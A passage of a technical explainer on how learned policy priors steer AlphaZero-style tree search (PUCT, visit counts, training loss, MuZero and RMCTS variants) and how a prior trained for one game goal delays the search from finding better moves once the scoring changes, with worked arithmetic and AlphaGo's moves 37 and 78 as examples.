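# Learned policy priors in AlphaZero-style tree search, and what happens when the goal changes

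## How AlphaZero-style systems choose a move and train their policy network

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero are game-playing programs that DeepMind published between 2016 and 2019. AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero play the board game Go. AlphaZero also plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and MuZero adds Atari video games. All of them choose a move by looking ahead through a tree of possible continuations. That tree is far too large to search in full, so the programs use neural networks to narrow the search. One of these, the policy network, assigns a probability to each legal move in a position. The probabilities it assigns before any search are called the *policy prior*, and the search spends most of its effort on moves with high prior probabilities.

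DeepMind trained each program for one goal. In chess, AlphaZero's training counted a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose someone enters a trained copy in an event where only wins count, so that a draw is worth the same as a loss. This change matters because AlphaZero can draw many of its games against a strong opponent. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), it won 28 of 100 games against the champion chess program Stockfish and drew the other 72. The person entering the copy can rewrite the scoring so that a drawn final position counts as −1, but the policy network keeps its old weights. It still recommends the moves that served the old scoring, including moves that steer a bad position to a safe draw. Whether the search finds the winning attempts anyway depends on how it uses these recommendations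 and on how training shaped them.

### The game tree and the two networks

The root of a game tree is the current position. Each legal move leads to a new position, which has legal moves of its own, and so on to the end of the game. If each position offers about *b* moves and a game lasts about *d* moves, the tree contains roughly *b* to the power *d* sequences of moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives *b* as about 35 and *d* as about 80 for chess, and *b* as about 250 and *d* as about 150 for Go. This gives about 10^123 sequences in chess and 10^360 in Go.

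A program can cut such a tree in depth or in breadth. To cut the depth, it stops at some position and uses the value network to estimate how well that position will turn out, instead of searching below it. This *value estimate* runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. To cut the breadth, the program examines most moves in each position little or not at all, and uses the policy network to choose which moves to examine more.

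AlphaGo used two separate networks to recommend moves and evaluate positions. From AlphaGo Zero on, one network does both, and its two outputs share all but the last few layers. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* compared the two arrangements on a fixed set of games. Combining the networks slightly lowered the accuracy of the move predictions but raised playing strength by around 600 Elo points, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. It also makes the goal harder to change later, because the recommendation and the evaluation depend on mostly the same weights, and training for the old goal shaped those weights through both outputs.

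### From simulations to a move

The search consists of *simulations*, each a single pass from the current position down the tree to a new position and back up. Chess programmers count simulations as "nodes". For every move in every position it has reached, the program stores the move's prior probability *P*, its *visit count N* (how many simulations have passed through it) and its average value *Q*. Each simulation has four steps.

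1. Select. Starting at the root, the program picks the move with the highest sum of *Q* and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to *P* and shrinks as *N* grows, under a rule that goes by the name PUCT. The program repeats this in the next position, and the next, until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expand. The program adds the new position to the tree and runs the policy network on it. The resulting probabilities become the priors of the moves available there, and all their visit counts start at zero.
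3. Evaluate. The value network estimates how well the new position will turn out. If the game is over there, AlphaZero uses the actual result.
4. Back up. The program walks back to the root. At each move along the path it adds one to *N* and averages the new estimate into *Q*, so that a position good for one player counts as bad for the other.

Suppose three simulations have passed through a move and returned 0.2, 0.4 and 0.0. The move's visit count is 3 and its average value is 0.2. A fourth simulation goes deeper, meets a strong reply and returns −0.2. The count rises to 4, the average falls to 0.1, and the next simulation is a little more likely to try a different move. The move's prior, *P*, stays the same throughout the search because the network computes it only once, when the position enters the tree.

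To evaluate a position, AlphaGo also played the game out to the end with a much faster and cruder move predictor, then averaged the result with the value network's estimate. DeepMind calls these fast playouts *rollouts*. AlphaGo Zero and its successors dropped them.

When the simulations run out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average value. Silver and colleagues prefer the visit count because it is less sensitive to outliers. A move with two visits and an average of 0.6 may have had two lucky evaluations, while an average of 0.5 over 900 visits is more reliable. The match version of AlphaGo searched for longer whenever the most visited move and the highest-valued move differed.

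AlphaGo Zero turns the counts into a probability distribution, which Silver and colleagues write as π:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

Here τ is a "temperature". Suppose a search ends with 960 visits to move A, 480 to move B and 160 to move C. At τ = 1, the distribution is each move's share of the visits, which is 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. At τ = 0.5 it sharpens to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as τ approaches zero, all the probability goes to A. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves to get variety, then played the most visited move.

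The number of simulations a program may run before each move is its *budget*. AlphaGo Zero had 1,600 per move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, used 800 for MuZero in board games and 50 in Atari. These budgets are tiny compared with the size of the tree. AlphaZero also searched far less than conventional chess programs, examining about 80,000 positions per second in chess while Stockfish examined about 70 million. It could win with so few only because its search was highly selective. The selection rule favours high-prior moves at the start and high-value moves in the long run, so a bad prior eventually loses its influence, but the budget may well run out first.

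### What each policy network learned to predict

The four programs use their priors in much the same way, but the priors do not all represent the same thing. AlphaGo guided its search with a network trained to predict human moves. DeepMind trained it on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games by strong amateurs on the online KGS Go Server, adjusting the network to raise the probability it gave to the move the human had played. The best version predicted the human's move in 57.0% of positions it had not seen.

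DeepMind also took a copy of the human-trained network and trained it further through games against earlier versions of itself, rewarding wins. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games when both played without search, yet AlphaGo as a whole played better when the original guided the search. Silver and colleagues guess that this is because humans choose among a diverse set of promising moves, while training for wins concentrates on a single best move, but they report no experiment that isolates this cause. Still, the result shows that a network that is better at picking a move is not necessarily better at picking which moves to examine. DeepMind used the copy to generate the games from which the value network learned to predict the winner.

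AlphaGo's prior predicted what a strong human would play, but the search could select a different move. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used, according to *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's history of the project. The company does not explain where the figure comes from. If it is the policy network's output, the search selected the move despite a very low prior.

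AlphaGo Zero used no human games, so its policy network learned to imitate the program's own search. After each search in a training game, the program stored the distribution π of visits over the moves, and the network learned to output that distribution from the position without searching. AlphaZero and MuZero kept this target. MuZero also learns a model of the game, while the earlier programs use the rules.

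| Program | What the policy prior learned to predict | What the value estimate learned to predict |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Moves by strong human players | The winner of games that a policy network plays against itself |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | The search's visit counts | The winner of games that the search plays against itself |
| AlphaZero (2017) | The search's visit counts | The result of such games, with draws as 0 |
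| MuZero (2019) | The search's visit counts | The result in board games; the discounted future score in Atari |

Some automated theorem provers have since adopted the design, with proof steps as the moves. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in the formal language Lean, uses an AlphaZero-style value network, and together with AlphaGeometry 2 it reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, 2026). *Aristotle* (2025) describes a similar Lean prover, and *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) trains a prior on visit counts to guide proofs about security protocols.

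### The loss function and one turn of the loop

Training adjusts the weights of a network so as to reduce a number called the loss. For AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero it is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where *z* is the final result of the game from the point of view of the player to move, *v* is the network's value estimate, *π* is the search's distribution over moves, *p* is the policy prior, and θ stands for the weights. The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the result that the game actually had. The last term, with its small constant *c*, discourages large weights and has nothing to do with the game. MuZero's loss has the same parts plus one for predicting the immediate reward, and adds them up over several imagined steps ahead.

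The middle term, the cross-entropy, trains the prior. In the earlier example, the visit shares for moves A, B and C were 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If the network's prior for them was 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, the term is about 1.30. Its minimum, about 0.90, is reached when the network outputs the visit shares exactly. A policy network computes a raw score for each move and then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is *p* − *π*, which is −0.40 for A, +0.40 for B and zero for C. A training step therefore raises A's score, lowers B's and leaves C's alone. The result of the game does not appear in this calculation, so the policy target for the position would still be 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 if the program went on to lose.

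In this position, most early simulations go to B because its prior is 0.70, but they reach mediocre positions. A few simulations try A and return better values, which draws more simulations to A, and it ends up with 960 of the 1,600 visits. The program plays a move, and when the game ends, it stores the position with its visit shares and the final result. Training then raises the prior for A from 0.20, perhaps to 0.50 after a while. When the same position or a similar one comes up again, the search starts with A and can use the simulations it saves to look further down that line, where it may find that A is better than it appeared or that it has a flaw. The new visit counts become the next training target.

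Silver and colleagues describe the search as an operator that improves a policy, since the search's distribution usually selects much stronger moves than the prior. Each round of training transfers some of that improvement to the network. AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Each new version of the network had to win more than 55% of a 400-game test before it could generate training games. AlphaZero dropped the test and updated one network continually.

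A move with a very low prior gets no visits, so its training target is zero, which keeps its prior low. To prevent this, DeepMind added random noise during training games to the priors at the root, the position where the search starts. The prior used there was three parts network output to one part noise, so that any move might be tried. Moves deeper in the tree keep the network's priors.

AlphaGo Zero's ratings indicate how much of the benefit of search ends up in the network. The full program, at five seconds per move, reached 5,185 Elo. The network alone, which played the move with the highest prior without looking ahead, reached 3,055. This was more than 2,000 points lower, but within 100 points of the original AlphaGo (3,144), which ran a full search on 176 graphics processors. Schrittwieser and colleagues similarly found that MuZero still performed well in Atari when it chose actions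 from the policy network alone, and they suggest that by the end of training the network had absorbed the benefits of search.

### What the prior forecasts

From AlphaGo Zero on, the policy prior is a forecast of how a search for the old goal will distribute its visits among moves, because the loss function trains the network to predict this. The forecast is approximate because the network has to generalise to positions it has never seen, and its targets come from many searches by slightly different versions of itself, all run with the search budget used in training.

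The old goal enters the training loop only through the score that the program assigns when a game ends. The value estimate learns to predict that score, and the search averages these estimates in the tree. The average values guide which moves the search visits, and the prior learns to predict the visits. By the end of training, the policy network therefore encodes the old goal, and changing the scoring alone does not remove it.

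Suppose AlphaZero stands worse in a chess position and has two reasonable moves. One forces a certain draw by repetition. The other keeps the game going and leads to a win 30% of the time, a draw 10% and a loss 60%. Under the old scoring, the drawing move is worth 0 and playing on is worth 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30. A search for the old goal will give most of its visits to the drawing move, and after training on many similar positions the network might give that move a prior of 0.95 and the other 0.05. If a draw now counts as a loss, the drawing move is worth −1 and playing on is worth 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, so playing on is clearly better. But the network still gives the two moves priors of 0.95 and 0.05, which correctly predict what the search would do under the old scoring.

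A move's prior is not its probability of winning. In the same example, the move with a prior of 0.05 wins three games in ten under the new goal, while the one with a prior of 0.95 never wins. The two quantities also differ under the old goal. Two moves that each win 90% of the time have to share the visits, so their priors can't both be 0.9, and the only legal move in a hopeless position has a prior of 1.

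Part of the prior must cover moves that any competent player would consider whatever their goal, since a chess player who needs a win has to notice captures and threats just like one who is content with a draw. But training moved AlphaGo Zero's prior away from general good sense about Go and towards the moves its own search for wins examined most. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to imitate human games, and compared the two on games between professionals. The imitator's top choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-trained network. With search added, the self-trained program was much the stronger player.

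### AlphaGo with and without its policy network

DeepMind measured how much the policy network contributed to AlphaGo's strength by running a tournament between versions with different parts removed. Each version ran on a single machine with five seconds per move. The three pairs below each used a different method to evaluate positions.

| How the program evaluated positions | Elo with the policy network | Elo without it | Difference |
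|---|---|---|---|
| Value network and rollouts | 2,890 | 2,077 | 813 |
| Rollouts only | 2,416 | 1,457 | 959 |
| Value network only | 2,177 | 1,655 | 522 |

In direct play, the complete program won 100% of its games, after rounding, against the version that lacked only the policy network (with a 95% interval from 96% to 100%). The policy network playing without search had a rating of 1,517, slightly above that of the version that searched with rollouts but had no policy network.

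The versions without the policy network still had a prior. They took their probabilities from what Silver and colleagues call the tree policy, a simple formula that scores moves by small local patterns of stones and a few handcrafted features. The complete AlphaGo also used this formula until the slower policy network had returned its output. A similar predictor with fewer features, used in the rollouts, correctly predicted the human's move 24.2% of the time. The tournament therefore compares a good predictor of human moves with a much weaker one. It didn't include a uniform prior, which gives every legal move the same probability and would presumably have done worse than either.

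A more accurate policy network can weaken the search if it is slower. DeepMind tried a larger network that averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. Without search, this version beat AlphaGo's standard policy network in 69% of games. With search, it won only 5%, because each evaluation took 55.3 milliseconds, compared with 4.8 for the standard network.

Winning was the goal both in these games and in the human games from which the network learned. The 500 to 1,000 Elo points therefore measure the benefit of a good prior when the goal stays the same. A prior that focuses the search this strongly on the right moves for one goal will focus it just as strongly on those moves when a new goal makes some of them wrong.

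## How the policy prior decides which moves are examined and played

PUCT, the rule that selects a move at each step of a simulation, is simple enough that one can calculate by hand how long a policy prior learned for an old goal can keep the search from selecting a move that would serve a new goal better.

### The PUCT formula

The score of a move *a* in a given position is

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(a)}$$

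*Q*(*a*) is the move's average value, *P*(*a*) its prior and *N*(*a*) its visit count. *N* is the total visits to all moves in the position. The constant *c* sets the weight of the bonus relative to the value.

Suppose the moves in a position have received 100 visits in total and *c* is 1.25. An untried move with a prior of 0.5 has a bonus of 1.25 × 0.5 × 10 = 6.25. If 24 of the 100 visits had gone to it, its bonus would be 6.25 / 25 = 0.25. A move with a prior of 0.05 would have a tenth of the bonus in both cases. As the search keeps returning to one move, that move's bonus shrinks and the other moves' bonuses slowly grow, because *N* grows while their own visit counts stay the same.

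Schrittwieser and colleagues scale the values of two-player games to between 0 and 1 so that they can be added to probabilities in this way. The examples below use the same scale, on which 0 is a certain loss and 1 is a certain win. A bonus of 0.25 therefore equals a quarter of the difference in value between a certain loss and a certain win.

In MuZero, *c* isn't quite constant. It grows slowly with the number of visits to the position:

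$$c(N) = 1.25 + \ln\frac{N + 19652 + 1}{19652}$$

This gives 1.29 after 800 visits, 1.95 after 20,000, 3.06 after 100,000 and 5.20 after a million. The growth is negligible in a short search but matters a good deal for moves with very low priors. Schrittwieser and colleagues took these constants from AlphaZero. The 2017 AlphaZero preprint used a fixed *c*, according to *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020), a theoretical analysis of the search rule.

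PUCT is a variant of the older rule UCT (upper confidence bounds for trees), which has no prior. The UCT bonus depends only on how often the search has visited the position and the move, so every untried move in a position has the same bonus and the search soon tries them all. PUCT can leave most moves untried for the whole search. Given unlimited simulations, it still converges on the best move if that move's prior is above zero. A move with a prior of exactly zero gets no bonus, however many simulations are run.

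### The first-visit threshold

Suppose a position has two moves, A and B. The policy network, trained for an old goal, gives A a prior of 0.99 and B a prior of 0.01. The search now uses a new goal, under which A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.9. To keep the arithmetic simple, every simulation through a move returns exactly that move's value. Untried moves start with an average value of 0, as in MuZero, and *c* stays at 1.25.

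The search begins with A because of its prior. After *N* simulations, all through A, A's score is 0.5 plus a small remaining bonus. B's score is its starting value of 0 plus 1.25 × 0.01 × √*N*, or 0.0125√*N*. Ignoring A's bonus, B catches up when 0.0125√*N* = 0.5, which is after 1,600 simulations.

In general, let *D* be the distance between the favourite's value and the starting value of an untried move, and let *p* be the untried move's prior. The search first tries the move after roughly

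$$N \approx \left(\frac{D}{c\,p}\right)^2$$

simulations. This is the *first-visit threshold*. It comes out slightly too low because A's own bonus has not quite vanished. With that bonus included, the scores cross at 1,793 simulations, where B has 0.5293 and A has 0.5292. The next table repeats the calculation for two other priors of B, giving A the rest of the probability each time.

| Prior of B | Short formula | With A's bonus, *c* fixed | With A's bonus, *c* growing |
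|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 31 | 31 |
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 1,793 | about 1,600 |
| 0.001 | 160,000 | about 162,000 | about 44,300 |

When *c* is fixed, a prior ten times lower makes the wait about a hundred times longer, because of the square. MuZero's growing constant cuts the longest wait in the table by almost three quarters, to 44,300 simulations, which is still 55 times the 800 that AlphaZero used for each move in training. At 800 simulations, with *D* at 0.5, the search only tries moves whose prior is above about 1.5%.

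The threshold does not depend on B's value. The search takes as long to try a move worth 0.9 as a move worth 0.1 with the same prior, because it can estimate a move's value only by trying it. Under UCT, with the same constant and starting value, the search would try B on its fourth simulation. It would also try every other legal move early on, about 35 in a chess position, both here and in positions deeper in the tree.

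Leaving moves out can do little harm when the goal stays the same. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained versions of MuZero on the Atari game Ms. Pacman with different numbers of simulations per move, and were surprised to find that it could learn effectively with too few simulations to try each of the eight available actions once. Such a search can still improve on its prior if training keeps correcting the prior for the current goal, but no such correction happens when the weights are frozen and the goal changes.

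### From the first visit to the move played

After its first visit, B has an average value of 0.9 and a score well above A's, so every later simulation goes to B. But the program plays the most visited move, and A already has 1,793 visits. B overtakes A only on B's 1,794th visit, after 3,587 simulations in total.

The move played in this position therefore depends on the simulation budget. With 800 simulations, all go to A, and the program plays A without examining B. With 2,000, B receives 207 visits, enough for the search to establish that B is much better, but the program still plays A because A has 1,793. With 4,000, B has 2,207 visits and the program plays B.

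A program can shorten the second stage by choosing its move based on values as well as visits. With a budget of 2,000, AlphaGo would have given B more time, because it searched further when the most visited move was not the one with the highest value. Czech, Korus and Kersting (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero*, compare the two most visited moves and, if the second has the higher average value, raise its share of the visits in proportion to the difference. With their settings, the correction at 2,000 simulations would lift B's share from 0.10 to about 1.54 before rescaling, against 0.90 for A, so the program would play B. Each of their changes to the search appeared on its own to strengthen their program at crazyhouse, a chess variant in which captured pieces return to the board. Neither method changes anything at 800 simulations, because B does not yet have a value to compare.

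Real evaluations are also less dependable than those in the example. Suppose the first simulation through B reaches a position that the value network wrongly evaluates as a certain loss, and returns 0 instead of 0.9. B's average is still 0, but its visit count is now 1, which halves its bonus. The search will not try B again until it has run about 6,800 simulations. Czech and colleagues report that, in practice, PUCT often needs an impractical number of simulations to return to the best move when the first visits to that move are misleading.

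The figure of 3,587 simulations also depends on B being clearly better than A. If B were worth 0.51 instead of 0.9, the search would still first try it after 1,793 simulations. But A's bonus would then be large enough to keep the search returning to A, and B's visit count would not catch up with A's until about 60,000 simulations. The search therefore needs far more simulations to overrule the prior for a small gain than for a large one.

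### What an untried move is worth

The threshold depends on *D*, and therefore on the value the search assigns to a move before trying it. With a starting value of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, the search treats every untried move as a certain loss. Other implementations use different starting values.

Czech and colleagues score games from −1 to +1 and start untried moves at −1, again the value of a certain loss. They double the initial value of *c* to 2.5 to suit the wider scale. Move A, worth 0.5 in the example, is worth 0 on their scale, so *D* is 1 and *D*/*c* is still 0.4. If *c* stays at 2.5, the search tries B after the same 1,793 simulations.

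A search behaves quite differently if it keeps the scale from −1 to +1 but starts untried moves at 0. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) describes AlphaZero's search with this starting value and illustrates it with rewards of +1 and −1. On that scale, 0 is halfway between a loss and a win. It also equals the value of A in the example, so *D* is zero, only the bonuses matter, and the search tries B after about 100 simulations.

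On the scale from 0 to 1, the search reaches B after 581 simulations with a starting value of 0.25, and after 217 with a starting value of 0.4. For 0.4, the short formula gives only 64, because it ignores A's own bonus, which is no longer small compared with *D*. The formula works best when the untried move starts far below the favourite and has a low prior.

In Atari, where scores have no fixed upper limit, MuZero rescales the values at each step so that the lowest value found anywhere in the tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. *D* is then a fraction of the range of values the search has found so far. If all the lines examined have similar values, rescaling magnifies the small differences between them, and an untried move starts at the bottom of that narrow range.

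Raising the starting value also makes the search try the many low-prior moves that really are bad, at every position in the tree, so with a fixed budget it can't look as far ahead. The pessimistic value makes sense when the prior is reliable, but the prior is least reliable after the goal changes.

*D* also shrinks when the favourite scores badly under the new goal. If A were worth 0.1 instead of 0.5, the search would try B after 217 simulations even with the pessimistic starting value. The earlier chess example, in which a draw now counts as a loss, is an extreme case. The drawing move had a prior of 0.95 and the move that plays on had 0.05. A forced draw is now worth 0 on the 0-to-1 scale, the same as an untried move. Once the search has found the repetition and scored it as a loss, it needs only about 18 simulations in that position before it tries playing on. An old prior delays the search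 from trying other moves the most when the move it favours is still fairly good under the new goal.

### Visit counts as a compromise with the prior

Another way to understand PUCT is to ask what distribution of visits it is heading for. Grill, Altché and colleagues showed that AlphaZero's visit counts approximately solve an optimisation problem. The problem is to choose a probability *y*(*a*) for each move so as to maximise

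$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda_N \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{y(a)}$$

The first sum is the average value of a move drawn from *y*. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far *y* is from the prior, which is zero when the two are equal. Optimisation with this kind of penalty is called *regularised policy optimisation*, where a policy is any rule that assigns probabilities to moves.

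The weight of the penalty depends on the number of visits *N* and the number of legal moves |*A*|:

$$\lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

For large *N* this is close to *c*/√*N*, so that four times as many simulations roughly halve the penalty. If *c* grows with *N*, as in MuZero, the penalty fades a little more slowly. A short search thus stays close to the prior and a long one follows the values. The solution has a closed form:

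$$\bar\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda_N\,P(a)}{\alpha - Q(a)}$$

The number α is slightly higher than the best move's value, and is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. A move gets more probability if its prior, in the numerator, is high, or if its value is close to α, which makes the denominator small. Any move with a prior above zero keeps some probability, because the penalty would become infinite if *y*(*a*) fell to zero.

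Frankston and Howard interpret this solution as the distribution of visits at which all moves have the same score, if one ignores the 1 in the denominator of the PUCT bonus. PUCT always sends the next simulation to the move with the highest score, and the extra visit lowers that move's bonus, so the scores gradually approach each other. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that pay out 60% and 40% of the time. The search never stops playing the worse machine, but that machine's share of the plays shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*.

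For the A/B example at 1,800 simulations, λ is 0.0294. Using B's true value of 0.9, the solution would be α = 0.9003, with 7.3% of the probability on A and 92.7% on B. The actual search made 7 of its 1,800 visits to B. The table compares B's share of the probability in the solution with its share of the actual visits at several simulation budgets.

| Simulations | Penalty weight λ | B's share in the optimal policy, if its value is known | B's share of the actual visits |
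|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.123 | 70% | 0% |
| 800 | 0.044 | 89% | 0% |
| 1,800 | 0.029 | 93% | 0.4% |
| 4,000 | 0.020 | 95% | 55% |

If the search had the correct value for B, B should get more than half of the probability from about 33 simulations on, even with a prior of 0.01. The penalty for departing from the prior is therefore a minor obstacle in this example, and the main one is that the search uses the wrong value for B because it has not examined that move.

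Grill and colleagues prove that each simulation goes to a move whose share of the visits is no higher than its share in the optimal policy. (The visit shares include one extra visit for every move, to avoid dividing by zero.) If the optimal policy stays the same, the visit shares can differ from it by at most (|*A*| − 1)/(|*A*| + *N*), which is less than 0.1% for two moves and 1,800 visits. But the optimal policy depends on the values found so far. Before B's first visit, its value is recorded as 0, and the optimal policy gives it only about one simulation in 1,800. After that visit, B's share in the optimal policy jumps to 93%. Because the earlier visits still count, its actual share does not reach 93% until nearly 25,000 simulations.

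This delay is one reason Grill and colleagues prefer the exact solution to the visit counts, particularly with small budgets. Another is that some moves need a large budget "to be sampled even once". An unvisited move has a training target of zero, so further training for the new goal with a budget of 800 would, noise aside, raise the network's prior for A even further.

To test the alternative, they built a smaller version of MuZero that used the exact solution in three places: when acting, when choosing moves inside the search, and as the training target for the network. On Ms. Pacman, with 5 simulations per move, the modified program learned faster and scored clearly better than the ordinary one. From about 24 simulations, the two were comparable. The modified program also did better at small budgets on simulated robots with many possible actions. They tested every network on the same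 goal they had trained it for, so these results show how much a small budget reduces performance in ordinary use. The effects of changing the goal have to be worked out from the arithmetic.

In the A/B example, choosing the final move by the exact solution would make the program play B as soon as the search had tried it once, after 1,794 simulations instead of 3,587. With a budget of 800, it would still play A. The change inside the search would help more, because the search would draw moves at random from the current optimal policy instead of always following the move with the highest score. That policy gives B a small probability from the start. Over 800 simulations, the search would have roughly a two in three chance of trying B at least once, and after that most of the simulations would go to B.

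### A search tree laid out by the prior alone

In January 2026 Frankston and Howard published RMCTS, a variant in which values do not influence where the search looks. At each position, the search uses one simulation to get the prior and value estimate from the network. It then divides the remaining simulations among the moves in proportion to the prior, rounding up or down at random where necessary. It repeats this at each resulting position until the simulations run out.

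RMCTS uses the values only after that, as it works back from the ends of the tree to the root. At each position it computes the optimal policy from the formula above, and the average value under that policy becomes the position's value for the level above. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with a one-player game. Going left ends the game with a reward of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, where left gives −3 and right gives 2. The network gives both moves equal probability at each choice, so a budget of 1,003 simulations splits evenly both times. A plain average of the two endings on the right would be −0.5, so going left would look better. But the optimal policy at the second choice puts 99.6% on the reward of 2. This raises the value of going right to about 1.98, and the program chooses it with a probability of 98.4%.

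In the A/B example with a budget of 800, RMCTS assigns about 8 simulations to B. If those return 0.9, the formula gives B about 89% of the final probability and the program plays it. The ordinary search, with the same budget and the pessimistic starting value, never tries B. RMCTS always examines a move once the budget exceeds about 1/*p*, or roughly 100 simulations here, whereas the budget the ordinary search needs before it first visits a move grows with 1/*p*².

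The disadvantage is that RMCTS can't reallocate simulations during the search. With 4,000 simulations, the ordinary search gives B 2,207, enough to look for strong replies and weaknesses several moves ahead. RMCTS gives B about 40, and the other 3,960 go to A however badly A turns out. Low priors also multiply along a line of play. If the right continuation after B also has a prior of 0.01, RMCTS gives it less than half a simulation on average. A later section discusses this problem for the ordinary search.

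Frankston and Howard accept this in exchange for speed. Because the positions examined do not depend on earlier results, the network can evaluate all those at the same depth in one large batch, and a search from a single position often runs more than 40 times faster. They played 64 games of Othello between the two methods, using the same network. With 256 simulations each, RMCTS lost by an average of 4.0 discs. With 512 against 256, it won by 7.2 and still needed only 178 milliseconds per game, compared with 2.3 seconds for the ordinary search. They think the fixed tree is the most likely cause of the deficit at equal budgets. The network had learned to win at Othello, which was also the goal of both searches. A fixed tree does little harm when the prior mostly favors the right moves, but these games can't show how much it would weaken play if the goal had changed.

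### Moves 37 and 78 in AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016 included two well-known moves that a model of human play would not expect. AlphaGo played the first, move 37 of the second game, and Lee played the other, move 78 of the fourth game, the only game he won. They are relevant here because AlphaGo's prior predicted human moves, while its search looked for winning moves.

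The unexplained figure of 1 in 10,000 for move 37 comes from a blog post after the match, in which Google described it as the chance "of being played by a human", based on "our data". Google gave the same round figure for Lee's move 78, which suggests an order of magnitude rather than a precise output. Google DeepMind's current history no longer mentions humans in connection with move 37. The figure more likely comes from a network trained on human moves than from a simple count of human games, since a position that far into a game of Go has usually never occurred before. That network need not be the prior that AlphaGo used in that search.

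If the prior really was 0.0001 and *D* was 0.5, the search would need 16 million simulations to try the move with *c* fixed at 1.25, or about 960,000 with MuZero's growing constant. AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions per second at the time, so the first search would take about four and a half minutes and the second 16 seconds. Each player had two hours for the whole game. These estimates are rough because AlphaGo's constants and starting values differed from those in the example, and *D* may have been much smaller. Still, it is plausible that a search of this size could find such a move, but a search of 800 simulations could not.

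In a blog post titled *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, the data scientist Katherine Bailey (2017) argued that the move must have had a very high value to make up for its low prior. She added that the search might never have tried it, since she found nothing in DeepMind's description of AlphaGo that guarantees every legal move an evaluation. Both points agree with the arithmetic above, in which a high value helps only after the first visit, but they remain inferences because the accounts of the match give neither the move's value nor its visit count. Move 37 is an example of a search playing a move that humans would almost never choose, but it cannot show how often this happens, because nobody notices the good moves that a search fails to try.

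AlphaGo's search had to anticipate Lee's move 78 as a reply to its own move. The search uses the same selection rule and policy network for the opponent's moves as for its own, so it can overlook strong moves by either side. Also, only some of the simulations in any earlier search reached the position before move 78. If the reply's prior was near 0.0001, AlphaGo may well not have examined it before Lee played it.

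AlphaGo then made a mistake at move 79, according to DeepMind's log of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016). Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, wrote during the game that the value network put AlphaGo's chances of winning at about 70% at move 79, and that the estimate did not drop sharply until move 87. His messages appear in WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016).

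The low prior of move 78 can explain why AlphaGo did not predict the move, but it can't by itself explain the mistake that followed. Once Lee had played it, AlphaGo searched from the new position, and that move's prior no longer mattered. Either the priors of later moves steered the search away from the right answer, or the value network misjudged the positions the search reached, or both. The 70% estimate shows that the evaluation was wrong, but poor priors could have contributed by keeping the search from the lines that would have corrected it.

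## Giving a trained system a new goal: what can be changed and what stays

In the example with moves A and B, the search took almost 1,800 simulations to visit B for the first time, even though it used correct values for the new goal from the start. In a real program, someone has to provide those values, and how hard this is depends on what the network learned to predict.

### Where the goal enters the program

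The goal affects four parts of an AlphaZero-style program: the rule that scores finished games, the value estimate at the leaves of the search tree, the policy prior at every position in the tree, and the assumption about how the opponent will play.

The scoring rule is ordinary code that a programmer can rewrite in a minute. But it only matters when a simulation reaches the end of a game, and most simulations stop earlier, at a position that the value network evaluates. If no simulation in a search reaches a finished game, as is almost always the case in a chess opening, the search produces the same numbers as before and the program plays the same move. Near the end of a game, the new rule does have an effect, but it can be odd. Suppose a draw now counts as a loss and the program can draw at once by repeating the position. The search scores the repetition as −1, while the value network still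 rates the level position one move earlier at about 0. The search therefore prefers to delay the draw, and it may keep delaying without doing anything to win.

A programmer can't edit the millions of weights behind the value estimate by hand, but can calculate a new number from the network's output for the search to use, or replace that output with a different evaluation function. If this is the only change, the search correctly ranks the moves it examines according to the new goal, but the old prior still determines which moves those are, as happened with A and B.

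A programmer can overwrite the prior too, for example by giving every legal move the same probability, but changing the prior alone doesn't change the goal. In the earlier chess example, under ordinary scoring, the drawing move had a value of 0 and a prior of 0.95, while playing on had a value of −0.30 and a prior of 0.05. If someone swaps the priors but keeps the values, a search of 800 simulations with the constants used above first tries the drawing move after about 64 simulations. By the end, that move has about 73% of the visits, so the program still takes the draw.

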